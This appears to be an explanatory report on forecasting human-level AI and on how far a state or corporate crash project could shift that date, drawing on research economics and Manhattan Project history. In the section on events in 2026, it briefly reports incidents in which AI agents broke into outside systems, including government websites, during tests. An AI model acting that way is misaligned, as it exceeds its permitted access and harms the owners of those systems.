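# Forecasting human-level AI and how far a government or corporate "Manhattan Project" could shift the date

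## What is being forecast, and what an "AI Manhattan Project" would be

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that is at least as good as people at nearly all cognitive work, such as programming, research, legal drafting and management. Some forecasters expect it before 2030, others around the middle of the century or later. They disagree partly about the technology and partly about politics and money, because a government or company might mount a crash project. Such a project spends far more than usual, under strategic urgency, to reach a technical goal sooner. People usually call this an "AI Manhattan Project", after the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

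It is hard to discuss how far an "AI Manhattan Project" could shift the date without knowing which date the forecaster means and what the project would involve. People who use the phrase often differ on both.

### Which milestone

In late 2026, the best AI systems work as agents that often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. But people still direct much of this work, and AI has not taken over whole professions.

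How close that is to human level depends on the measure. The oldest one still in use is the Turing test, proposed by Alan Turing in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran five-minute versions of it. Judges took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model instructed to play a human character, for the person 73% of the time. Anyone who had forecast when a machine would pass the Turing test could fairly say it had happened, but GPT-4.5 could not have done most people's jobs.

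The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead defines its milestones by the work AI can do. Its Automated Coder exists when a leading AI company would rather give up all its human programmers than all its AI programmers. Its more demanding milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), requires a system that matches or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of cognitive work. Years may separate the two, because a company could have an Automated Coder while its systems were still poor at choosing research directions or running a negotiation.

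Automating all occupations is harder still. It includes physical work, so it requires robots as well as software, and the date depends on the occupation that is hardest to automate. Small changes in wording matter too. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median answer was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that could do the same for every occupation. The answers are nearly seventy years apart, although most readers would take the questions to be almost the same. A crash project that brings one of these milestones forward by five years might bring another forward by five months, or not at all.

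### A date is a spread of probabilities

A careful forecaster gives a probability distribution, which divides 100% of probability among the possible dates, rather than a single year. Here is an invented forecast for TED-AI, as if written in December 2026. It covers only seven years to keep the sums short, whereas a real one would cover every year.

| Year of arrival | Probability | Probability of arrival by then |
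|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 10% |
| 2029 | 25% | 35% |
| 2031 | 20% | 55% |
| 2034 | 15% | 70% |
| 2041 | 15% | 85% |
| 2055 | 10% | 95% |
| 2100 | 5% | 100% |

The mode is 2029, the single most likely year. The median is 2031, the year by which the running total of probability reaches 50%. The mean is 2038, the average of the years weighted by their probabilities. The 10th percentile is 2028, the year by which the total reaches 10%, and the 90th is 2055. This forecaster could therefore truthfully answer "when?" with 2029, 2031 or 2038, and two people with the same beliefs could give dates nine years apart if one reported the mode and the other the mean.

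The mean is high because of the last few rows. Moving the final 5% from 2100 to 2200 would raise it another five years, to 2043, without changing the mode or the median. Forecasters mostly quote medians because of this sensitivity, and because the mean isn't finite if they allow any chance that the milestone never arrives.

Distributions over arrival dates tend to have this long late tail, and the arithmetic behind it is simple. The time left, T, is roughly the work left, W, divided by the speed of progress, s:

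T = W / s

If the best guess for T is six years, but progress could be three times faster or slower than the forecaster thought, the milestone could arrive in two years or in eighteen. That is four years early or twelve years late, so the same proportional error shifts the date much further on the slow side. The milestone also can't arrive before today, while an unforeseen obstacle can delay it for decades.

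The shape of the distribution matters because a crash project can only affect cases in which the milestone has not arrived by the time the project is running. In the example above, a project that began running in 2030 could not change the 35% probability that the milestone arrives in 2028 or 2029. It could bring the median forward by at most one year, from 2031 to 2030. The mean might move forward by much more, because late cases affect it more strongly.

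### Four features of a Manhattan Project

The US Army ran the original Manhattan Project from 1942 under General Leslie Groves and produced a working bomb by July 1945. The project cost about $2 billion at the time and employed around 130,000 people at its peak. People discussing an AI version refer to four of its features, and a project could have some of them without the others.

Funding is the easiest to compare across eras, because it can be measured as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. The Manhattan Project cost roughly 0.4% of US GDP in its most expensive year. With GDP now a little over $30 trillion, the same share would be about $125 billion a year. Private companies already spend more than that on data centres, so a project of that size would not stand out.

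Consolidation means putting the computing power and staff of several AI developers under one project. Groves similarly brought rival universities' physicists and the industrial firms that built the plants into a single organisation. Chips are the scarce resource in AI, and each leading company now trains its own models on its own share.

State direction means that a government sets the goal and decides who works on what. In the Manhattan Project of the 1940s, the US government was also the only customer and owned the plants. A company could run a crash project without state direction, for instance by buying its competitors. A government could also direct research while spending little.

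The original Manhattan Project was so secret that Harry Truman learned what it was for only after becoming president. Secrecy protects a lead over rivals, but it also cuts researchers off from colleagues who might have helped them. Of the four features, it is therefore the most likely to delay human-level AI.

### Who has proposed or predicted one

The most formal proposal comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that Congress created in 2000 to advise it on the security implications of trade with China. Its *2024 Report to Congress* came out on November 19, 2024, with the support of all twelve members. The first of the report's ten key recommendations was that Congress set up and fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual policy term for something like human-level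 AI.

The Commission recommended that Congress give the executive branch authority and funding for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommended that the secretary of defence give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the top priority under the rules that require American suppliers to fill defence orders ahead of other customers. It did not name a sum, ask for the companies to merge or ask for the research to become secret. It therefore proposed two of the four features: funding, and a moderate amount of state direction through contracts and priority access to supplies.

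The Commission's definition of AGI combines two standards. The systems must be "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" and must also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The first standard resembles human-level AI, but the second is at least as demanding as TED-AI. A programme could meet the first years before the second, and Congress would have no agreed way to tell whether the goal had been reached.

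In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted, rather than proposed, that "some form of government AGI project" would exist by 2027 or 2028, and said it could start as early as late 2026. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. Spending $1 trillion in one year would take about 3% of GDP, roughly eight times the Manhattan Project's peak share. Aschenbrenner's project has all four features, although he did not think it required nationalisation. He compared the arrangement to the use of defence contractors such as Boeing, whose B-29 bomber cost more to develop than the atomic bomb.

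In Aschenbrenner's account, models visibly improve each year, and scientists, executives and officials gradually come to agree that AGI is near, much as physicists came to accept after 1939 that a bomb was possible. Then something frightens the government, perhaps a model that helps novices make biological weapons or hacks critical systems by itself, or the discovery that Chinese spies have got into the laboratories. Officials conclude that a lead of a few months could decide a war and that no start-up can protect its models from a determined state, so they step in. Aschenbrenner thought the need for security alone was nearly enough to bring this about. He pointed to the spring of 2020, when Congress went from apparent indifference about Covid to spending more than a tenth of GDP within weeks. He also expected the government to be late and clumsy, as it was with the atomic bomb, when more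 than two years passed between Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939 and the full-scale effort of December 1941.

The main reply is that the same premises would have led people to expect Manhattan Projects that never happened. Every modern army needs electricity, steel, explosives and computers, but governments did not take over those industries. They bought the products and kept secret only the last few steps of making a weapon. Someone who has electric power and jet engines still cannot build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the engineers who know how to use them. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state controls nearly the whole chain from raw material to finished device.

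The two sides disagree about whether advanced AI will be more like a bomb or more like electricity. If a model needs particular data, tools and instructions before it is useful to a military, the state can guard those and leave the model to private firms. But if a single system can carry out almost any task on command, a thief would need nothing else to use it, and a government will want to guard the system itself. Defenders of Aschenbrenner's view add that frontier AI has a choke point that electricity never had, because the chips and data centres needed to train the best models are enormously expensive. Neither side can settle this yet. Even if governments do get closely involved, they may not speed up AI development. They could offer help with network security in exchange for a say in decisions, without funding a crash project.

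Events in 2026 give some support to the early steps in Aschenbrenner's account but little to the later ones. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies disclosed new incidents that month in which AI agents broke into outside systems, including government websites, during tests. These incidents are a mild form of one of the shocks he had in mind. The companies responded by slowing down. Anthropic called on the industry to develop AI less quickly, OpenAI joined it in a pledge to do so and paused training of its most capable models, and the White House produced a voluntary agreement. Aschenbrenner's window runs to 2028, so his prediction could still come true.

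### The nuclear language and its critics

American officials have embraced the comparison. Energy secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). His department wrote on X that AI "is the next Manhattan Project" (quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*). The White House declares on its *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* website that the country is in a race for "Super Intelligence", its preferred name for AI, and intends to win.

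Gibbons, writing in the national-security magazine *War on the Rocks*, thinks this language is misdirecting policy. One of her objections is that nuclear weapons and AI cause harm in different ways. A president who orders a nuclear launch could directly kill millions of people within half an hour. The head of an AI company who releases a model causes harm only indirectly, if other people use the model maliciously at scale. Nuclear weapons also have no equivalent of releasing a general-purpose capability to the public and then improving it. Gibbons grants that the analogy is right about one thing, the danger of leaving enormous responsibility with single individuals. She concludes that the US government needs space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, which is hard to reconcile with a race.

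The historian Adam Tooze objects to the comparison for different reasons. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he argued that people turn to history when they are uncertain and find a story with a reassuring ending, in this case that the nuclear arms race was managed. In a column published by the Chinese magazine Caixin (2026), under a title that translates as "No, the AI race is not today's Manhattan Project", he stressed that the bomb was a state project from the beginning, while AI developed in private companies, out of the commercial logic behind search engines and advertising algorithms.

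For a forecaster, Tooze's point about origins is probably the most useful of these. Groves built an industry where none existed, so nearly all his spending went to work that would not otherwise have happened. An AI project would start with an industry already racing at great expense, so its effect should be measured against what those companies would have done anyway. Success would also be harder to define, because a bomb either explodes or doesn't, while human-level AI could be said to arrive at several different points. Officials could therefore announce a Manhattan Project more easily than they could say what would count as completing it.

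### What exists at the end of 2026

The Genesis Mission is the programme that officials most often compare with the Manhattan Project. President Trump created it on November 24, 2025, through the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), which calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". McKenzie (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* that members of the administration also likened its scale to that of the Apollo programme.

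Its purpose, however, is to apply AI to science. The order put the Department of Energy in charge of a platform that joins the national laboratories' supercomputers and commercial cloud computing to the government's scientific datasets. Researchers would use it to train AI models for particular sciences and to build agents that test hypotheses and run experiments. The department had 60 days to list at least twenty scientific challenges, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on at least one of them. Its launch statement, *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), gave the aim as doubling the productivity and impact of American research. Trump did write of a "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization", and some of the work may well improve AI itself,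 but the order sets no goal of human-level AI or anything like it.

The funding is also much smaller than the Manhattan Project's. By July 22, 2026, federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to 278 projects, chosen from over 5,000 applications, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). Even if the agencies spent all of it in one year, that would be about 0.016% of GDP, one twenty-fifth of the Manhattan Project's peak share. The average is about $18 million per project, and spreading money that widely is close to the opposite of consolidation. The state does direct the Mission, and the order adds a little secrecy by requiring agencies to vet users and protect classified data. But the Mission leaves the race to human-level AI much as it was, so treating it as the AI Manhattan Project would mislead a forecaster.

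The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six AI companies concluded on September 29, 2026, is a voluntary safety agreement rather than a Manhattan Project, although the leading American developers signed it. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but the Accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). At the same time, Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres and planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories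 remain competitors with their own chips and staff. If the Accord changes the date of human-level AI at all, it will be because audits take time or because data centres get permits more easily.

China's aims are harder to judge, partly because much of the recent English-language material comes from American politicians who want a stronger response to China. In a joint report on Chinese AI models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that China distributes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as a deliberate strategy backed by state policy and capital. Another House committee alleged that Beijing wants to control "the full AI stack", from chips to applications, according to *US Congressional Committee accuses China* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission devoted a chapter of its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* to the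 same ambition.

Taken at face value, these accounts describe a good deal of state direction and money, but they describe industrial policy for a whole sector. A government that encourages its companies to publish their models is acting quite unlike Groves when he ran the Manhattan Project. As of early December 2026, neither Washington nor Beijing has announced a project that pools the leading developers' computing power and staff to reach human-level AI. A secret project would not have been announced, but it would still need to get chips and researchers from somewhere.

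## When extra money can shorten a research project

Even if a government found the chips and researchers for an AI Manhattan Project, human-level AI would arrive sooner only if more people and machines could speed up the remaining work. Only some research can be sped up this way, and whether a field's research can may change within a few years, as it did for nuclear physics in the 1930s.

### Surface area and the runway

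Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, illustrate the difference with a thought experiment. Suppose the US government had spent 40% of GDP on military uses of nuclear physics from 1932, a hundred times the Manhattan Project's peak share. They think it would probably still not have had a working bomb by 1935. Chadwick discovered the neutron only in 1932, nobody identified nuclear fission until the end of 1938, and officials would not have known what to buy. By 1942 physicists had divided the problem into parts that different teams could work on at the same time, such as uranium isotope separation and metallurgy.

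A problem's surface area is how readily it divides into parts that many people can work on at once. When the surface area is small, progress depends on a few people making a series of theoretical discoveries, and hiring thousands more does little to speed it up. As the surface area grows, extra money speeds up progress more. The runway is the stage at which the remaining work is clear enough for a crash project to finish it within a few years. Levin and Maas have in mind work that would otherwise take more than a decade being finished in between three and a half years, as with the atomic bomb, and eight years, as with the Moon landing.

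The claim about 1932 is plausible but slightly oversimplified. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and almost certainly split some atoms without realising it. With a hundred times as many physicists looking, somebody might have noticed. Money spent before the runway can therefore bring it closer, though nobody can say by how much.

For AI, Levin and Maas describe three scenarios. In the one they thought most likely in 2020, the field was approaching the runway but still lacked some basic discoveries. In another, the field was already on the runway, because existing methods would reach human level with enough computing power, and a rich state could reach that level first by outspending any company. In the last, there is no runway, because a cheap and unpredictable discovery suddenly makes existing systems far more capable, and a crash project never has anything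 large to build.

This last scenario deserves more weight than Levin and Maas gave it. They considered it unlikely because the atomic bomb, the Moon landing, the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider all took large-scale engineering. But a list of megaprojects leaves out discoveries that needed little money.

### The six signals in 2026

Levin and Maas also proposed six signals that a field is nearing the runway. AI meets some of them much better than others.

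The test that AI research most clearly meets is capital intensity, meaning that progress depends on things money reliably buys, in this case computer chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up only about a third of the cost of training leading models. It also cites an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

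The next signal is a known production function, meaning a reliable estimate of how much a given amount of chips, data or staff will improve performance. AI has only a partial one. Cunningham and colleagues report that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, by about 15 points for every tenfold increase. The Manhattan Project's physicists could estimate how much uranium a bomb needed, but nobody knows which score would correspond to human-level AI, or whether any would.

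Feedback is fast in some kinds of work and slow in others. A computer can quickly test a program or check a formal proof, which helps explain why AI has advanced so far in coding and mathematics. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that a large training run can take months. Testing whether a system can manage a year-long project may take a year.

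Rival AI companies also pursue parallel approaches to training methods, data and tools for agents, so one failed idea rarely stops everyone. But most of them rely on the same family of large neural networks, and if that family has a limit, they will all reach it.

AI research falls furthest short on having its sub-problems mapped. Researchers have no agreed list of tasks that, once solved, would add up to human-level AI. They can name gaps, such as learning efficiently in unfamiliar settings or having the "taste" to choose good research directions, both of which Cunningham and colleagues mention. But nobody can write a specification for research taste like the one a chemist in 1942 could work to for pure uranium.

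The last signal is how the best-informed companies and governments behave, and this evidence has reversed since 2020. At that time, no AI laboratory had multibillion-dollar annual funding, although five technology companies each had research budgets above $10 billion. Levin and Maas inferred that insiders didn't believe AI had reached the runway. They estimated that a crash project would cost roughly $80 billion a year, which they thought was effectively beyond private means. Private spending has since passed that level, so by the same reasoning AI would now be on the runway.

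Heavy spending doesn't prove the spenders right, though. Much of the computing power serves paying customers, and a company could profit from that without reaching human-level AI. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' budgets rest largely on investors' expectations rather than current revenue. The companies also watch one another, so their five large budgets don't reflect independent judgments. Levin and Maas warned that sponsors can be mistaken, citing the US military's Strategic Computing Initiative of 1983 to 1993, and conceded that nine out of ten crash projects might start too early.

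On balance, AI in late 2026 seems to be on the runway for whatever more computing power and engineering can achieve, with an unknown amount of other work left over. Private companies are already well down the runway, though, which makes this less encouraging for a government project. Levin and Maas thought of a crash project as 10 to 100 times larger than existing efforts. The industry spends over $125 billion a year, so a project ten times larger would take more than 4% of US GDP, and one a hundred times larger would take about 40%, the share in their example about 1932.

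### The research production function

To estimate how many years a project might save, forecasters borrow a formula from economics. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed it because earlier models implied that growth should speed up as countries put more resources into research, and it hadn't. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as:

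(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the level of technology, such as how efficiently an algorithm uses computing power. The left side is the proportional rate at which A improves, I is research effort, and θ is a constant.

The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much faster research progresses when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed. If it is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the speed by only 41%. The usual reason for expecting a value below 1 is duplicated effort. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two teams that write the same paper produce only one idea, whereas two factories that make the same product produce twice as much as one.

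The other exponent, β (beta), covers ideas getting harder to find. When it is positive, each advance makes the next one cost more effort. This matters less to a crash project than one might expect. Integrating the formula from today's technology A₀ to a target A₁, with constant effort over a time T, gives:

I^λ × T = (A₁^β − A₀^β) / (β × θ)

The right side doesn't contain I, so multiplying the effort by ten divides the time by 10^λ for any value of β, even though harder ideas make the whole project take longer.

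Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a claim now known as Brooks's law. The people already doing the work have to train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a hundred form 4,950. The production function leaves out this early loss because it treats a new recruit as fully useful from the first day. A project with six years left can probably make up for a bad first year, but one with eighteen months left might finish later than if it had hired nobody.

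### A worked example

Suppose human-level AI is six years away at today's level of effort, and a government multiplies the researchers, along with everything they use, by ten. With an exponent of 0.5, research goes about 3.2 times as fast (10^0.5). If all the work can speed up, the six years shrink to about 1.9.

Extra money probably can't shorten serial bottlenecks, which are steps that must wait for earlier ones. For example, a team may need to see how a large model turns out before it can design the next. If such steps take up two years of a six-year project, and ten times as many researchers would do the rest 3.2 times as fast, the project would take 2 + 4/3.2, or about 3.3 years. It would take 0.6 years if ten times the researchers meant ten times the speed on every step.

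If S of the T remaining years are serial and effort rises by a factor of k, the remaining time becomes S + (T − S)/k^λ years. This table shows the result for a tenfold increase in effort.

| Exponent | Speed of the divisible work | No serial years | 2 serial years | 4 serial years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 times | 3.8 years | 4.5 years | 5.3 years |
| 0.4 | 2.5 times | 2.4 years | 3.6 years | 4.8 years |
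| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 1.9 years | 3.3 years | 4.6 years |
| 0.8 | 6.3 times | 1.0 years | 2.6 years | 4.3 years |
| 1.0 | 10 times | 0.6 years | 2.4 years | 4.2 years |

If four years of the work must be done serially, the exponent hardly matters, because even perfect division of labour saves less than two years. Each further tenfold increase in money also saves less time. With an exponent of 0.5 and two serial years, the first saves 2.7 years and the second would save only another 0.9.

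Ten times the money may also buy less than ten times the effort. Erdil and colleagues point out that a large buyer drives up prices, and that new hires may be less productive than the average existing researcher. If each unit of effort cost twice as much, effort would rise only fivefold and the total in the example would be 3.8 years.

The most unrealistic assumption is that effort would otherwise have stayed constant. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration has staff and computing power for experiments each tripling every year. At that rate, companies would reach ten times today's effort in 2.1 years without a crash project. A crash project that kept its effort at ten times theirs would in effect run the ordinary schedule 2.1 years early, so it could save at most 2.1 years, whatever the exponent. With no serial years and an exponent of 0.5, human-level AI would take about 4.0 years instead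 of the 1.9 in the table. A crash project would therefore bring the date forward most if private investment would otherwise have stalled.

### What the exponent might be

The best direct estimate for software comes from Erdil and colleagues' study of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, between 2013 and 2024. They compared improvements in the engine's efficiency with the number of test games its developers' shared system completed each day, and estimated an exponent of 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. Because they measured input in tests rather than people, the result is better evidence about running extra experiments than about hiring. It also comes from a single program with an unusually clear measure of success.

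Their estimates for other software are too uncertain to use. The central estimate for computer vision is 1.4, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed, but the 90% range runs from 0.29 to 6.0. Much of the range reflects their starting assumptions, because they had only one long-run rate of progress for each field.

Forecasting models use lower values. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets the exponent for programmers working in parallel at about 0.5. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses 0.4 for software in one calculation and 0.14 in another. With the *GATE* values, ten times the effort multiplies speed by 2.5 and 1.4 respectively. Older studies of patents and research spending, collected in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), mostly found values between 0.1 and 0.6.

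A λ between 0.2 and 0.6 is a reasonable but loosely supported working assumption. λ is hard to estimate because research effort and technology usually grow together. In US data from 1948 to 2014 their correlation is 0.974, and Erdil and colleagues calculate that the 67 yearly observations give only about as much information as three would for separating λ from β. They could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers made no difference. They therefore doubt the well-known finding that ideas are getting harder to find, at least where it rests on these data.

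Forecasters should also check which number a source reports. Many papers give the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. A ratio of 1 fits an exponent of 0.2 as well as one of 0.8, so forecasters can't use it to estimate how much time a sudden increase in effort would save.

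No single exponent can be right for very large increases. With an exponent of 0.5, a million times the effort would shorten six years of divisible work to about two days. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, rejects this kind of result. He argues that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they must find, install and test each improvement before starting on the next.

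In Trammell's alternative model, useful effort is limited either by the supply of researchers and equipment or by the tools and organisation for dividing and recombining their work, whichever is scarcer. He thinks researchers and equipment have usually been scarcer, so the simple formula may be adequate for a tenfold increase. The ceiling set by tools and organisation matters more if AI supplies millions of extra researchers. Trammell says almost nobody has studied how fast this ceiling rises, and suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem to see when extra agents stop helping.

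### Staff or computing power

The worked example multiplied everything by ten, but a government might find it easier to recruit people than to obtain chips, or the reverse. Economists disagree about whether the two are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, good researchers can make up for scarce chips by designing better experiments, but if they are complements, extra researchers will have to wait for chips.

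Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computing power became cheaper relative to wages. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research staff, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. The estimate was 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, which suggests that companies could easily substitute one for the other. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate fell to about zero, which implies that extra staff would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

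They had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. A constant error in that ratio would not affect the results, but if the ratio changed over time, either result could be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from October 2026, leaves the question to future research.

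Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that computing power is a weaker limit than studies of other industries imply. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so researchers can run fewer experiments at the largest scale than they could ten years ago. Yet algorithms have kept improving. Researchers may also be able to learn enough from small experiments. But Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and confirm.

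For a tenfold increase, much of this disagreement turns out to matter little. Forethought uses a standard formula in which computing power C and labour L, both measured relative to today, count equally:

Speed = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

More negative values of ρ (rho) mean stronger complements. If C stays at 1 and L grows without limit, the speed approaches a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ). The last column applies the same formula to a project with ten times the staff.

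| ρ | Ceiling with unlimited staff | Speed with ten times the staff |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times | 1.8 times |
| −0.4 | 6 times | 2.4 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 2.8 times |
| 0 | none | 3.2 times |

The −0.4 comes from a study of US manufacturing, while Forethought thinks the value for AI research is between −0.2 and 0. The ceilings on research speed differ enormously across these values, but the speeds with ten times the staff are similar. The extra staff would be nearly worthless only if something like Whitfill and Wu's second result were right.

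The share of the work that depends on computing power may matter more. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates this share at about two-thirds, based on what AI companies spend. If that is right and ρ is 0, hiring ten times the staff without adding chips would multiply research effort by only 2.2. With an exponent of 0.5 and two serial years, the six-year project in the worked example would then take 4.7 years, instead of the 3.3 it would take with ten times the research effort. Recruiting alone would therefore save only about half as much time.

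Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. A government would want those answers before deciding whether to hire people or buy chips.

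## What past crash projects did to the date

The relationship between research inputs and output is too uncertain to settle how much time an AI Manhattan Project would save, so people usually argue from history. The atomic bomb, the Moon landing and the Covid-19 vaccines all arrived at or near a promised date. Two state projects for machine intelligence in the 1980s missed their aims. To learn from any of these, a forecaster needs to know what people understood at the start, what date they expected and when the result came, all of which are well recorded. The forecaster also needs to know when the result would have come without the project, and the records are not good on that.

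### What physicists knew before the Manhattan Project

German chemists discovered fission in December 1938, and the first test bomb exploded on July 16, 1945. For about half that time, governments did little. Enrico Fermi, who later built the first reactor, saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939, according to the Department of Energy's official history, *Manhattan Project* (2010). The US government's first payment, in February 1940, was $6,000. A bomb needed uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest. A single laboratory spectrometer in 1940 would have taken 27,000 years to separate a gram.

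The MAUD Committee (1941), a British government panel, made the bomb look practical. Its members concluded that about 25 pounds (11 kg) of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, and that a plant costing roughly £5 million could make enough for three bombs a month. In July 1941, a draft of their report reached Vannevar Bush, who ran the US government's wartime research office. Two American reviews had just failed to convince him that uranium would matter in the war.

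By November 1941, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941) considered a uranium bomb "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be". But it could estimate only that the bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235.

A commenter on the forum post *Manhattan project for aligned AI* points out that the Manhattan Project's date depended mainly on how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and how fast a plant could separate it, neither of which was known. A plant separating 1 kg a day, for example, needs ten days for a 10 kg bomb and 25 days for a 25 kg bomb. During 1942 the estimate of the amount needed rose from between 5 and 10 kg to as much as 25 kg, which made the planned plants larger and more expensive.

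This simple division leaves out the design of the bomb, which was fairly easy for uranium and hard for the alternative, plutonium. A uranium bomb could work by firing one piece of uranium into another with a gun, but plutonium would start to react too early in a gun, so scientists had to compress it with explosives. As late as April 1945, Groves (1945) reported in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that unsolved scientific difficulties had ended hopes of having such a bomb that spring.

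### Several routes at once

In May 1942 Bush's deputy, James Conant, counted five methods of making the explosive material that seemed about equally likely to succeed, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account. Three separated uranium-235 with centrifuges, porous barriers or magnets. The other two made plutonium in a reactor, using either graphite or heavy water to slow the neutrons. Taking all five to production would cost about $500 million. The programme's leaders feared that dropping any method might cause a serious delay, so they decided to pursue several at once.

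Trying the methods one after another would have been much cheaper, but each failure could have delayed the project by a year or more. Paying for several at once avoided some of this delay. In November 1942 the leaders dropped the centrifuge because parts of the prototype kept failing from vibration. They decided to build full-scale plants for the porous-barrier method, the magnetic method and the graphite reactor without waiting for pilot plants. On December 1, a day before Fermi's team achieved the first chain reaction, Groves told the chemical company DuPont to begin designing and building the plutonium works. According to the Department of Energy history, this haste meant that engineers froze designs before research was finished, and the plants needed repeated shutdowns and repairs during trial runs.

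Groves wrote that the planners had expected at least one of the three methods to meet insurmountable difficulties. All three worked, but none was so much better that he could safely abandon the others. Engineers eventually ran the uranium methods in sequence, feeding one plant's partly enriched output into the next. They also added thermal diffusion, which the government's uranium committee had rejected in 1940. A planner in 1942 would have had little chance of choosing that combination.

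The project also competed with other wartime programmes for materials. Bush (1942) warned in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* that without the highest priorities nobody could predict a date, and that delays might make the project pointless for the war. The Manhattan District's *Priorities Program* records that officials at first gave the project the same general rating as other war construction, to avoid attracting attention. But the project could give critical orders an AAA rating, which put them ahead of nearly everything else.

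### The dates they forecast

The official histories preserve enough forecasts to compare with the result.

| Forecast made | By | Date given | Compared with July 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1941 | National Academy of Sciences committee | Not before 1945 | Correct |
| Mid-1941 | MAUD Committee | Material for the first bomb by the end of 1943 | About 18 months too early |
| November 1941 | National Academy of Sciences committee | Three or four years, with all possible effort | Correct |
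| March 1942 | Bush | 1944 | 7 to 18 months too early |
| May 1942 | Leaders of the American programme | Six bombs by July 1944 | More than a year too early |
| December 1942 | Bush's Military Policy Committee | Good chance of regular production by mid-1945 | Nearly correct |

The forecasts became more optimistic after the Americans decided on an all-out effort. Bush's forecast of March 1942 followed early success with the magnetic method. According to the Nuclear Museum, some people at the May meetings thought that six bombs might be ready as early as January 1944. Smyth, then a member of the uranium committee, later wrote that its forecasts of January 1942 "were no more than guesses". The two correct forecasts from 1941 may have been partly luck, since the committee that made the first had not yet worked out how a bomb would function.

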